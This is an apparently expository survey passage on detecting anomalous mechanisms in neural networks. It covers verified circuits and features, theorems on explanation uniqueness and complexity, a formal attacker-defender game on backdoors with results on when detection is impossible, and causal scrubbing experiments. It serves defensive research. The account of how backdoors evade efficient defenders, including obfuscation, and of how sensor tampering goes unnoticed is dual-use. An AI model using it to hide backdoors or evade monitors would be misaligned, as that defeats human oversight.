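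Prophecy can also apply its rules to new inputs while a network is in use, labelling the network's behaviour correct, incorrect or uncertain. Unlike mechanistic anomaly detection, it derives its rules from examples of both right and wrong answers, not from trusted data alone, and can use them without a proof. For CLIP, a much larger model that matches images to captions, Gopinath and colleagues tested rules only statistically. On new images, the best rule for correct answers was right about 67% of the time.

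*AntidoteRT* (2022) uses similar patterns to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor, but it needs a few triggered examples to learn from, which someone with only trusted data would not have.

Other researchers have used activation patterns to choose which inputs a proof should cover. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the small neighbourhoods around known inputs used in most proofs don't include new test inputs. They proposed proving claims about every input that shares a pattern instead. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest pattern sufficient for a proof, since earlier patterns included many redundant neurons. In an anomaly criterion, dropping a redundant condition reduces false alarms but may also admit inputs that reach the output in a new way.

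### ARC's objection

ARC supported the work of Gross and colleagues, but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every way parts of a network can affect one another, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound.

ARC's example is an image network in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. The weights between the two neurons seem to explain the later one, but proving anything about it requires ruling out interference from all the other neurons, such as an "anti-curve detector" that cancels the first neuron's effect. Researchers normally assume no such neuron exists until somebody finds one.

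These worst cases add up quickly. Suppose 10,000 incidental interactions each move an output up or down by 0.01. The total change is typically about 1 if their directions are unrelated, but 100 if they all point the same way. A proof has to allow for a change of 100 unless it rules that case out.

Showing this means proving an absence of structure, which is often beyond current methods even in pure mathematics. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem, which they call compounding structureless errors, even in a one-layer network. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic arguments about the typical case.

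If incidental interactions make it impossible to prove that a = 1 forces the output, the premise must also restrict the interacting values. Ordinary inputs that fall outside those restrictions then match no case, so an anomaly detector is likely to raise false alarms.

But the same strictness means a proof can detect a substitution that surprise accounting and causal scrubbing can miss. In the earlier network whose three usual mechanisms contribute 1, −1 and 1, an explanation that mentions only the first predicts every trusted output. The first mechanism alone doesn't guarantee an output of 1, however, because the second could cancel it. A valid premise is that the first and third are both active. The second can subtract at most 1 and the fourth never subtracts, so the sum is at least 1 and the output is 1. When the third fails and the fourth replaces it, the premise is false and the criterion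 flags the input. The premises must refer to the separate mechanisms, because a premise about their sum would let the input pass.

### What a checked proof settles

Christiano and colleagues describe a proof verifier as a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Choosing which arguments to supply can mislead a heuristic estimator but not a sound verifier. This matters if the explanations come from an AI system that nobody trusts yet. The drawback is that the verifier returns "unknown" until it receives a valid proof.

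The certainty applies only to what the proof establishes. A later proof can't refute that, but it can change whether the output for a new input counts as having a normal reason. In the example network, proving the case for b leaves the case for a true but changes Q from abnormal to normal.

### Provably sufficient features

Work in 2025 and 2026 uses proofs to find which parts of an input are enough to guarantee a single output. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) define a set of input features as sufficient if, when those features are fixed, the network's predicted class stays the same however the others vary within a distance ε of the original input. The set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. Earlier definitions let the other features take any value, but *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) says explanations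 of complex models are meaningful only if the distance is limited.

In one small example, the input is (0, 1, 1) and the two classes score 15 and 46. If the second and third features are fixed at 1 and the first varies between 0 and 1, the first class scores between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed features are sufficient to determine the predicted class.

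If the other bits can take either value, the minimal sufficient set in the example network is {a} for P and S, and {b} for Q. R has two such sets, {a} and {b}, so a method that returns only one could give either as the reason for R, depending on the order in which it tries to remove features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which one feature is sufficient by itself and two others are sufficient together.

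Each attempted removal requires a new proof. Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to settle a case, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. This took about two minutes per image for handwritten digits and almost three hours for traffic signs. Two popular methods that test sufficiency by sampling were mostly faster, though one was slower on handwritten digits, and at most 25% of the explanations these two methods produced were sufficient.

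Boumazouza and colleagues remove many features at once by calculating a limit on their combined effect. Two features can each be irrelevant alone but matter together, so testing them one by one would not justify removing both. On one traffic-sign network, they found a sufficient set of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while the best earlier method took 185 seconds to find one of 338. Their final sets were smaller on three of the four networks in the main comparison. They also produced explanations for ResNet-2B, a small residual network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, and believe these are the first formal explanations for an architecture this complex.

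These guarantees may not reveal a backdoor, because the definition identifies features that keep an answer the same under small changes to the input, which need not be the features that produced it. In the traffic-sign tests, ε was 0.01, so each feature could change only very slightly. A trigger made of black and white squares would probably still work after such changes, and a sufficient set could then leave out every pixel of the trigger.

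### Provably sufficient circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the idea from input features to circuits, which are selected parts of a network. They define two guarantees, each with a tolerance δ:

- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the full network's for every input in a continuous region, with the rest of the network fixed at chosen values.
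- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on each of a list of inputs stays within δ of the full network's when the rest of the network takes any values that some input in a region can produce.

Patching robustness is a worst-case version of causal scrubbing. In the example network, suppose the region contains all eight inputs and δ is less than 1. The circuit that contains only a then fails, because changing b from 0 to 1 on an input where a and b are both 0 changes the output. Under causal scrubbing, the same circuit kept 99.89% of the performance, since b is rarely 1. If the region includes only inputs with b = 0, the circuit passes on P, R and S but fails on Q, which is what we want. The result therefore depends on whether the trusted region allows any tampering, however rare.

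To check either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network and have a verification program bound the difference between their outputs. They compared input-robust circuits with circuits that they had tested only on sampled inputs:

| Images | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Parts in proven circuit | Time to find proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
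| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second each to find. The proven ones were only slightly larger, so the guarantee mainly adds computing time. The networks are standard benchmarks for verification programs, and the CIFAR-10 network is a small ResNet. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

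A proven circuit can still contain mechanisms that cancel out. In one example from Hadad and colleagues, three components calculate x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is 1 if an odd number of these values are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing any single component changes the output on some inputs, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish several kinds of minimal circuit, some of which are much harder to find than others.

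*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit a method finds will stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. It repeatedly deletes random examples and leaves undecided any component whose membership in the circuit is unstable. For anomaly detection, this would guard against a single tampered example in the trusted data changing the explanation, but it does not guarantee that the circuit's output matches the network's.

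## Theorems on uniqueness and computational cost

A proof that a circuit is sufficient for an output does not show that it is the only sufficient circuit. If several explanations of a network are equally valid, an anomaly criterion may give a different result for each. Theorems and exhaustive counts on small networks show how many explanations satisfy the usual definitions. Other theorems concern the computation needed to find an explanation or to tell two mechanisms apart.

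### Definitions that accept unrelated models

Whether one causal model counts as an abstraction of another depends on which interventions the definition covers and how freely they can be translated. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) starts with exact transformation, a permissive definition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. This definition uses one translation for states, another for interventions, and a probability distribution over each model's background conditions. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, after every permitted intervention, the translated low-level results have the same distribution as the high-level results.

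Under this test, two unrelated models, such as one of a thermostat and one of an election, can each count as an abstraction of the other. Suppose each model has one background condition with probability 1, and the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. Each model then has a single possible outcome, and the translation can send every state of one model to the outcome of the other.

Requiring the match to hold for every distribution excludes this pair, but still allows a pair of models with different causal structures. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ in one model, while the two variables have separate causes in the other. If the permitted interventions set X₁ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second, X₁ and X₂ are then equal in both models, so each model counts as an abstraction of the other.

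This works only because the translation turns an intervention on one variable into an intervention on two. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive the translation of interventions from the translation of states. They also require every high-level state to correspond to some low-level state. Their strictest definition is constructive abstraction, which gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and requires a low-level counterpart for every high-level intervention.

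### Any algorithm can match any network that solves the same task

Constructive abstraction may be too strict for neural networks, which often spread one piece of information across many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to each layer's activations and match the resulting coordinates to an algorithm's variables. To swap a variable's value, they apply the map, replace the coordinates matched to that variable, and apply the inverse map. The definition does not limit how complicated the map can be.

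Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The theorem covers interventions that use values which can arise from actual inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
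- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in a compatible order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output on every input.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Because the activations identify the input, the map can put the value of an algorithm's variable in one coordinate and keep the remaining information in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates determine what the algorithm would output. By the third assumption, some activations make the rest of the network produce that output, so the inverse map can convert the swapped coordinates into those activations. Without a swap, the inverse map returns the original activations, which already produce the right output.

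A small version of this works on the example network, where the output is 1 if a or b is 1. Let d be 1 when a and c differ, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm could first calculate d, then output 1 if d and c differ or if b is 1. Since d and c differ exactly when a is 1, the algorithm always gives the same output as the network. The alignment map replaces a with d and leaves b and c unchanged.

On S, a and c are both 1, so d is 0. Replacing d with its value on P, which is 1, makes d equal to c, so the algorithm outputs 0. In the network, converting back gives a = 0, so the output is also 0. All other swaps agree too, so the algorithm is a perfect match, although it gives c a role that c does not have in the network.

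P now gets its output from d = 1 and c = 0, while S gets it from d = 0 and c = 1, a combination that makes up only 0.1% of the behaviour on trusted data. Because this share is below ε = 0.002, the epsilon criterion allows a sub-explanation to omit this route, so it now flags S as well as Q.

### How complicated an alignment map should be

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice. They used interchange intervention accuracy to compare leaving the neurons as they are, using a linear map, and training a reversible neural network as a non-linear map.

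One task was to compare two pairs, which Geiger and colleagues use as their main example. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer of the trained network, which would suggest that the network no longer stores the two comparisons there in an accessible form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

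The other task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The randomly initialised models do not satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the maps must have supplied some of the ability to do the task.

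An algorithm that first copies one of the four objects stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps. The name-order maps also failed on names that were not in their training data. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and suggest considering generalisation when judging a match.

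Another remedy is to allow only linear maps. This excludes the map in the example above, because no linear function of a and c equals d for all four combinations of the two bits. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance during training more closely than the accuracy of non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively persuasive but could not formalize the intuition. But networks also store some information non-linearly. Language models, for example, can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and a detector that considers only linear maps could miss a mechanism that uses such a representation.

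A compromise is to penalise complicated maps, much as surprise accounting penalises long explanations. This requires deciding how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide this and recommend doing it case by case.

### Counting the explanations of one network

There are many possible explanations of how a network computes even a simple function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list all the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

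The circuit-first search removes neurons and connections, and keeps every circuit that still calculates XOR perfectly. It then looks for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit the neuron's activations. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

The algorithm-first search starts with a formula for XOR and looks for groups of neurons that match its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. There are 56 such formulas at the depth considered. The search tested only two of them on this network but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two.

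The numbers grew with the size of the network:

| Search | Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search. Training a network to calculate several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

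Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid ones. The whole network therefore has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

These counts are large partly because the tests are lenient. A circuit passes if it can calculate XOR by itself, even if the full network doesn't rely on it. If two neurons copy the same bit, a circuit that contains either one may pass. Méloux and colleagues point out that under full causal abstraction, an explanation would have to account for all the network's internal states and justify every omission. They also doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation just because it has one more neuron.

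### Using several explanations at once

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting many explanations, as long as each helps predict or control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

This is less satisfactory for anomaly detection, where the explanations may classify the same input differently. One could flag an input if any explanation flags it, but this would accumulate false alarms. If 45,500 explanations each wrongly flagged one input in 10,000, independently of one another, about 99% of normal inputs would raise an alarm. Real explanations of one network would overlap, so the rate would be lower, but it could still be far too high.

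One could instead flag an input only if every explanation flags it. In the example network with ε = 0.002, this works for the three readings in the section on heuristic arguments and the algorithm that uses d. They give different results for R and S, but all flag Q. However, an algorithm with the single variable "a or b" also matches the network perfectly and does not distinguish tampering from the normal mechanism, so including it lets Q pass. Accepting several explanations therefore still requires a rule for which ones to accept.

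Makelov and colleagues argued that inserting a value into a network can create an interpretability illusion, a misleading picture of the usual mechanism, by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls behaviour. That may be enough for steering the network, but an anomaly detector has to distinguish a dormant pathway from the usual one.

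### Finding a small circuit

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the cost of such searches in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They show that many questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons are intractable. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can answer these questions for every network in polynomial time (a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the network's size). Many of them remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

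A simple network shows why finding the smallest circuit is hard, even for a single input. Suppose a hidden layer has one neuron for each person in a group, and the next layer has one for each language. A language neuron is on if at least one of its speakers' neurons is on, and the output is 1 only if every language neuron is on. In the full network, all the neurons are on. A circuit with the same output has to keep every language neuron and enough person neurons to cover all the languages, so finding the smallest circuit means finding the smallest group of people who together speak every language. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. If an algorithm could solve it in polynomial time, every problem whose proposed answers are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

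Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes only one run, but checking that it works on all inputs can be hard. For example, a circuit that always outputs 1 matches the full network only if no input makes the network output 0, and ruling out such an input may require searching an enormous number of possibilities.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier problems that are tractable. One is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and has at least one part whose removal would change it. Suppose the full network gives the right output on an input, but an empty circuit does not. If one removes the parts in a fixed order, the output must change at some point, and the circuit just before the change is quasi-minimal. Binary search finds such a circuit in about 20 runs for a network with a million parts.

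The result may contain many unnecessary parts. On R, it also depends on the order of removal, as the minimal sufficient set of features did.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and a search may be much easier on trained networks. Méloux and colleagues still take the results as a sign that interpretability may have fundamental limits.

### The explanation with the fewest bits

Surprise accounting requires searching for the explanation with the lowest total bit count. If an explanation can be any program that predicts the network's outputs, no algorithm can find the lowest total for every network.

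No program can calculate the lowest total for every table of outputs. If one could, a search program could use it to go through all possible tables in order and stop at the first whose lowest total is above one million bits. Such a table exists because only finitely many tables have totals of a million bits or less. The search program produces this table exactly, so it is itself an explanation that leaves no surprise, and its total is just its own length. If that length is less than a million bits, the table's lowest total is also below a million, which is a contradiction. If the search program is longer, the same argument works with a much larger number in place of a million, because the larger number adds very little to the program's length.

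The same argument shows that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, is uncomputable. One can still try programs and keep the best explanation found so far. But since no general method identifies the programs that never halt, one can't always rule out a better one.

A better explanation can change a verdict. In the earlier calculation with 8,000 trusted samples, b took 10 bits to describe and saved only 9.1, so Q looked abnormal. If someone later found a way to describe b in 9 bits, the best explanation would include b and Q would pass.

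As with the epsilon criterion, the problem becomes decidable by exhaustive search if the list of arguments is finite and the estimator always halts. The 23 features of Hilton's circuit give about 8.4 million selections, which a computer can check easily. Checking every selection from 100 arguments would take about 40 trillion years at a billion selections per second. Limiting the length and running time of programs also makes the search finite, but the best explanation then depends on the limits.

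### Mechanisms that may be hard to tell apart

Even when two mechanisms are well defined, it may be hard to determine which one produced an output. Christiano's example in the Alignment Research Center post on distinguishing mechanisms is Fermat's primality test, which both primes and Carmichael numbers pass. The danger is clearer when someone searches for a number that passes and has some other property. If the number must be a multiple of 3 greater than 3, the search excludes every prime and finds 561, a Carmichael number. Similarly, the search for the easiest way to make both sensors report a diamond selected tampering.

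Efficient tests can distinguish the two cases. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that, modulo an odd prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, by 561 leaves a remainder of 67. Since 67 is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 561, this shows that 561 cannot be prime without finding any of its factors.

Christiano thought it would be hard to automatically discover a test that separates the two reasons a number can pass Fermat's test, because no obvious procedure turns Fermat's test into such a test. A training process might therefore learn the equivalent of Fermat's test without learning to separate the two reasons. He hoped for a way to specify the better test with fewer additional parameters than Fermat's test needs, for example by pointing to parts of the original test and randomising them. This would suggest that learning to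 distinguish the mechanisms need not be harder than learning the behaviour.

In *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Benton separates two meanings of "distinguishable". The first is that an efficient test exists that identifies which mechanism a given network uses on any input. The second is that an efficient procedure can construct such a test from the network. Anomaly detection needs the second, because the test has to be found before it can be used.

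If no efficient test exists, training a model to report tampering cannot work, because the model has no feasible way to recognise it. Understanding the model's calculations would not provide one. Christiano's alternatives include making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task, and showing that a system which deliberately plans to tamper must be able to recognise what it is doing, even if the model that predicts the sensor readings cannot.

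### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes part of this problem as a game. The game's functions take n bits and return 0 or 1, and all belong to a class F that both players know.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance selects a trigger x∗ from that distribution.
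3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f∗, which must differ from f on x∗ but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f∗ and the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw further inputs from the distribution.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is correct for f, and rejecting is correct for f∗. If the attacker had no valid f∗ to offer, the defender wins that case automatically.

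The defender judges a function together with a particular input because judging the function alone can be impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected without an input that triggers them.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the random trigger. Otherwise, if F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could choose f to output 1 only on the trigger and f∗ to output 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with an unrelated input, and could do no better than guess.

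Unlike the other definitions, the game has a correct answer that does not depend on how anyone divides the function into mechanisms. But it covers a narrower problem. A backdoor has to change the original function's output, so the game does not cover two mechanisms that produce the same output on the same input.

The game also measures success over random triggers, so a high score does not guarantee that a defender will catch a particular rare kind of tampering. For the example network, let F contain only "a" and "a or b", and let the inputs follow the trusted distribution. The two functions differ only when a is 0 and b is 1, so the attacker has a valid backdoor for only one trigger in 10,000. A defender who accepts everything wins more than 99.99% of the time but always misses Q.

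### What a defender with unlimited computation can do

With unlimited computation, the defender's chance of winning depends on ε and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least t, and 0 otherwise" have VC dimension 1, because they can give any single number either value but cannot give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

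Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" as the VC dimension grows. The defender can therefore win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and otherwise has no such guarantee.

In the winning strategy, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the function received, and uses them to predict that function's value on the input in question, without looking for a trigger directly. A sample this small has at least a four-in-five chance of containing no input where f and f∗ differ, in which case the prediction is the same as it would be for the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects if most predictions disagree with the received function's actual value.

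The proof shows that the chance of losing is at most about 15 × VC(F) × ε. For a class with VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in ten million, this is 0.15%. But if the functions can take any pattern of values on a large set of equally likely inputs, the other values give no information about the correct value on the trigger, and no strategy can work.

### What an efficient defender can do

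The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask which classes are efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired confidence as long as ε is small enough. They prove that every class an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples is efficiently defendable. The defender learns several approximations of the function and takes a vote, as before.

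Christiano and colleagues prove that some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently in a model of computation where every program can consult the same random function. They conjecture that this also holds in the ordinary model if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

Decision trees give a more natural example of a fast defence. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to reject inputs whose leaf is too deep.

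For instance, suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects when an input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so its chance of reaching any leaf that deep is less than one in a million. Now suppose ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. The original and backdoored trees differ on every input that follows the same two paths as the trigger. If those paths end at depths d₁ and d₂, these inputs have a combined probability of at least 2^−(d₁ + d₂). This probability can be at most ε, so d₁ + d₂ must be at least 60. The original leaf is almost always shallower than depth 30, in which case the backdoored leaf is deeper than 30 and the defender rejects.

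This defence examines how the function reaches its output, takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, and needs no examples. It works because an unusual output in a decision tree requires an unusually long path. A general network may produce an unusual output without any such sign.

Christiano and colleagues prove a negative result for general circuits under the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. Such an obfuscator is a program that rewrites circuits so that no efficient observer can tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour was the original. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one in 2021 from well-studied assumptions about computational hardness.

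Under these assumptions, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. Even when the backdoor changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, no polynomial-time defender can beat guessing by more than a negligible margin.

This theorem separates the two meanings of "distinguishable" in Benton's comment. For each backdoored circuit in the proof, there exists a simple test that compares the input with the trigger, but no efficient procedure can reliably give the test's answer from the circuit and the input alone. The theorem therefore rules out a polynomial-time detector that works for every circuit, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces circuits like those in the proof.

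It is also unclear how much the class must be restricted to make defence possible. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. The theorem also does not cover ARC's proposal to build an explanation while a network is training, because the defender in the game is given only the finished function.

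## Experiments on small networks

The theorem about backdoored circuits relies on specially constructed functions, and networks trained in the ordinary way may be easier to explain. From 2022 to 2024, several groups tested this on networks whose mechanisms were known or simple enough to check.

### A network that checks parentheses

In 2022, Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The transformer had three layers, each with two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the string. It classified 99.99% of random test strings correctly.

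A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. In addition, when one reads it from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The string "())(" meets the first condition but not the other. Redwood's explanation has three parts (head 2.1, for example, is in layer 2, and the numbering starts at zero):

- **Output heads.** Only heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 indicate whether the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 indicates whether the string meets the right-to-left condition.
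- **Source of the counts.** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 read their information at the first parenthesis, where head 0.0 has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.
- **Source of the right-to-left result.** Head 2.1 combines a separate result from each position in the string.

Redwood measured performance by the network's loss, a penalty that grows with the probability the network gives to wrong answers. It set 100% performance at the original loss of 0.0003 and 0% at the loss with shuffled labels, 4.30.

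| Parts of the explanation tested | Loss after scrubbing | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Output heads | 0.30 | 93% |
| Output heads and source of the counts | 0.53 | 88% |
| Output heads and source of the right-to-left result | 0.68 | 84% |
| All three | 1.22 | 72% |

The score falls as the explanation becomes more specific, because each added claim permits more swaps. With all three parts, a single run can combine activations from up to 51 different strings, so small mistakes can lower the score substantially. For example, if each replacement has a 2% chance of carrying a sign of imbalance that the explanation omits, and head 2.1 receives 40 independent replacements, about 55% of balanced strings will get at least one such sign.

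An explanation can also score high while omitting part of what the network does. An earlier version, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compared the counts, recovered 88%. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised this to 93%, but there was no sign in the 88% score that a check was missing. The claim about head 0.0 made a similarly small difference, since the explanation recovered 88% with it and 84% when the head's output was treated as irrelevant.

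### Induction in a two-layer language model

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, tests an explanation of how a small language model continues repeated text. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no other processing layers. It splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared and the text now ends in "Durs", an induction head finds the token that followed "urs" last time and raises the probability of "ley".

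An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match. In the standard account of induction, a head in the first layer adds information about each token to the position after it. The key for "ley" then contains "urs", which matches the query at the second "urs". In this account, the key therefore depends only on this previous-token head, and the query and value depend only on the tokens themselves.

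The researchers tested the account on text where induction was likely to help. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. On the recovery scale, a loss of 0.160 therefore counts as 100% and a loss of 0.213 as 0%. The standard account recovered only 35%, and the researchers then revised it in four rounds.

| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
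|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads contribute through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads contribute without restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

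The researchers preferred the last version of the hypothesis, although it scored lower than the one before, because it is more specific. Three of the first-layer heads mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. Since a first-layer head receives only the tokens, attending to another copy has the same effect as attending to the current one. The hypothesis therefore doesn't need to specify where the copies are.

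Most of the improvement came from allowing more information through, and the researchers used the score to choose each change. The 86% shows that the model's induction depends on many more routes than the standard account includes. The researchers did not consider the final hypothesis fully specific or fully understandable to people.

### What "performance recovered" means

The 72% for parentheses and the 86% for induction are on different scales. For parentheses, 0% corresponds to shuffled labels, while for induction it corresponds to a model that works normally except for its induction heads.

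A model that ignores its input can score well on the parenthesis scale. Only 26% of the test strings are balanced, and a model that always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of 0.573, which counts as 87% of performance. One of the experimenters later pointed out that the complete explanation does worse, with a loss of 1.22. He still considered the result meaningful, because a scrubbed network remains very confident and its mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss. He expected that recalibrating its confidence would lower its loss well below that of the constant model.

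The accuracy figures partly support this defence. Under the complete explanation, the scrubbed network is right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced" and 61% with shuffled labels. But when the formula uses accuracy instead of loss, the same explanation recovers 54% of performance rather than 72%.

One of the method's creators came to doubt that he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but scores such as 20% or 50% only showed that an explanation was partly correct. He thought it plausible that such explanations were good enough for AI safety, but also that they were "so wrong as to be basically useless".

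In a later review of Redwood Research's post, co-author Buck Shlegeris still called the metric by far the most reasonable one. He valued it because it scored a whole explanation with a single number, which he thought required applying all the swaps at once. In his view, the main contribution was the negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He had come to doubt that anyone could find very faithful explanations of networks larger than toy models, and preferred to judge methods by how well they performed on tasks such as detecting tampering with measurements.

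These opinions are compatible, since a metric can rank explanations without showing how good an explanation has to be.

### Synthetic graphs with a known answer

For a trained network, nobody knows in advance which explanation is correct. In 2023, a team outside Redwood avoided this problem by applying Redwood's code to small computations they had written themselves.

One of these networks adds four digits from left to right, as ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. The team tested all 24 hypotheses about the order of the additions. After scrubbing, the error was 0 for the correct order and for the one that swaps x₀ and x₁, which leaves every intermediate sum unchanged. For the other orders, the error rose with the number of intermediate sums they got wrong. The error with shuffled labels was 68.2.

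The tests also confirmed that scrubbing can't distinguish features that always agree. On positive numbers, a computation that compares 1/x₀ with 1/x₁ passed the test for comparing x₁ with x₀. One of the method's creators responded that scrubbing can still distinguish, for example, two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis describes their intermediate steps.

In another test, a false hypothesis passed because its errors cancelled. The input is a list of numbers whose last entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is the sum of the list. The computation adds everything up correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter. To test it, scrubbing replaces this entry with one from a random list:

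| Original last entry | Replacement | Probability | Error after scrubbing |
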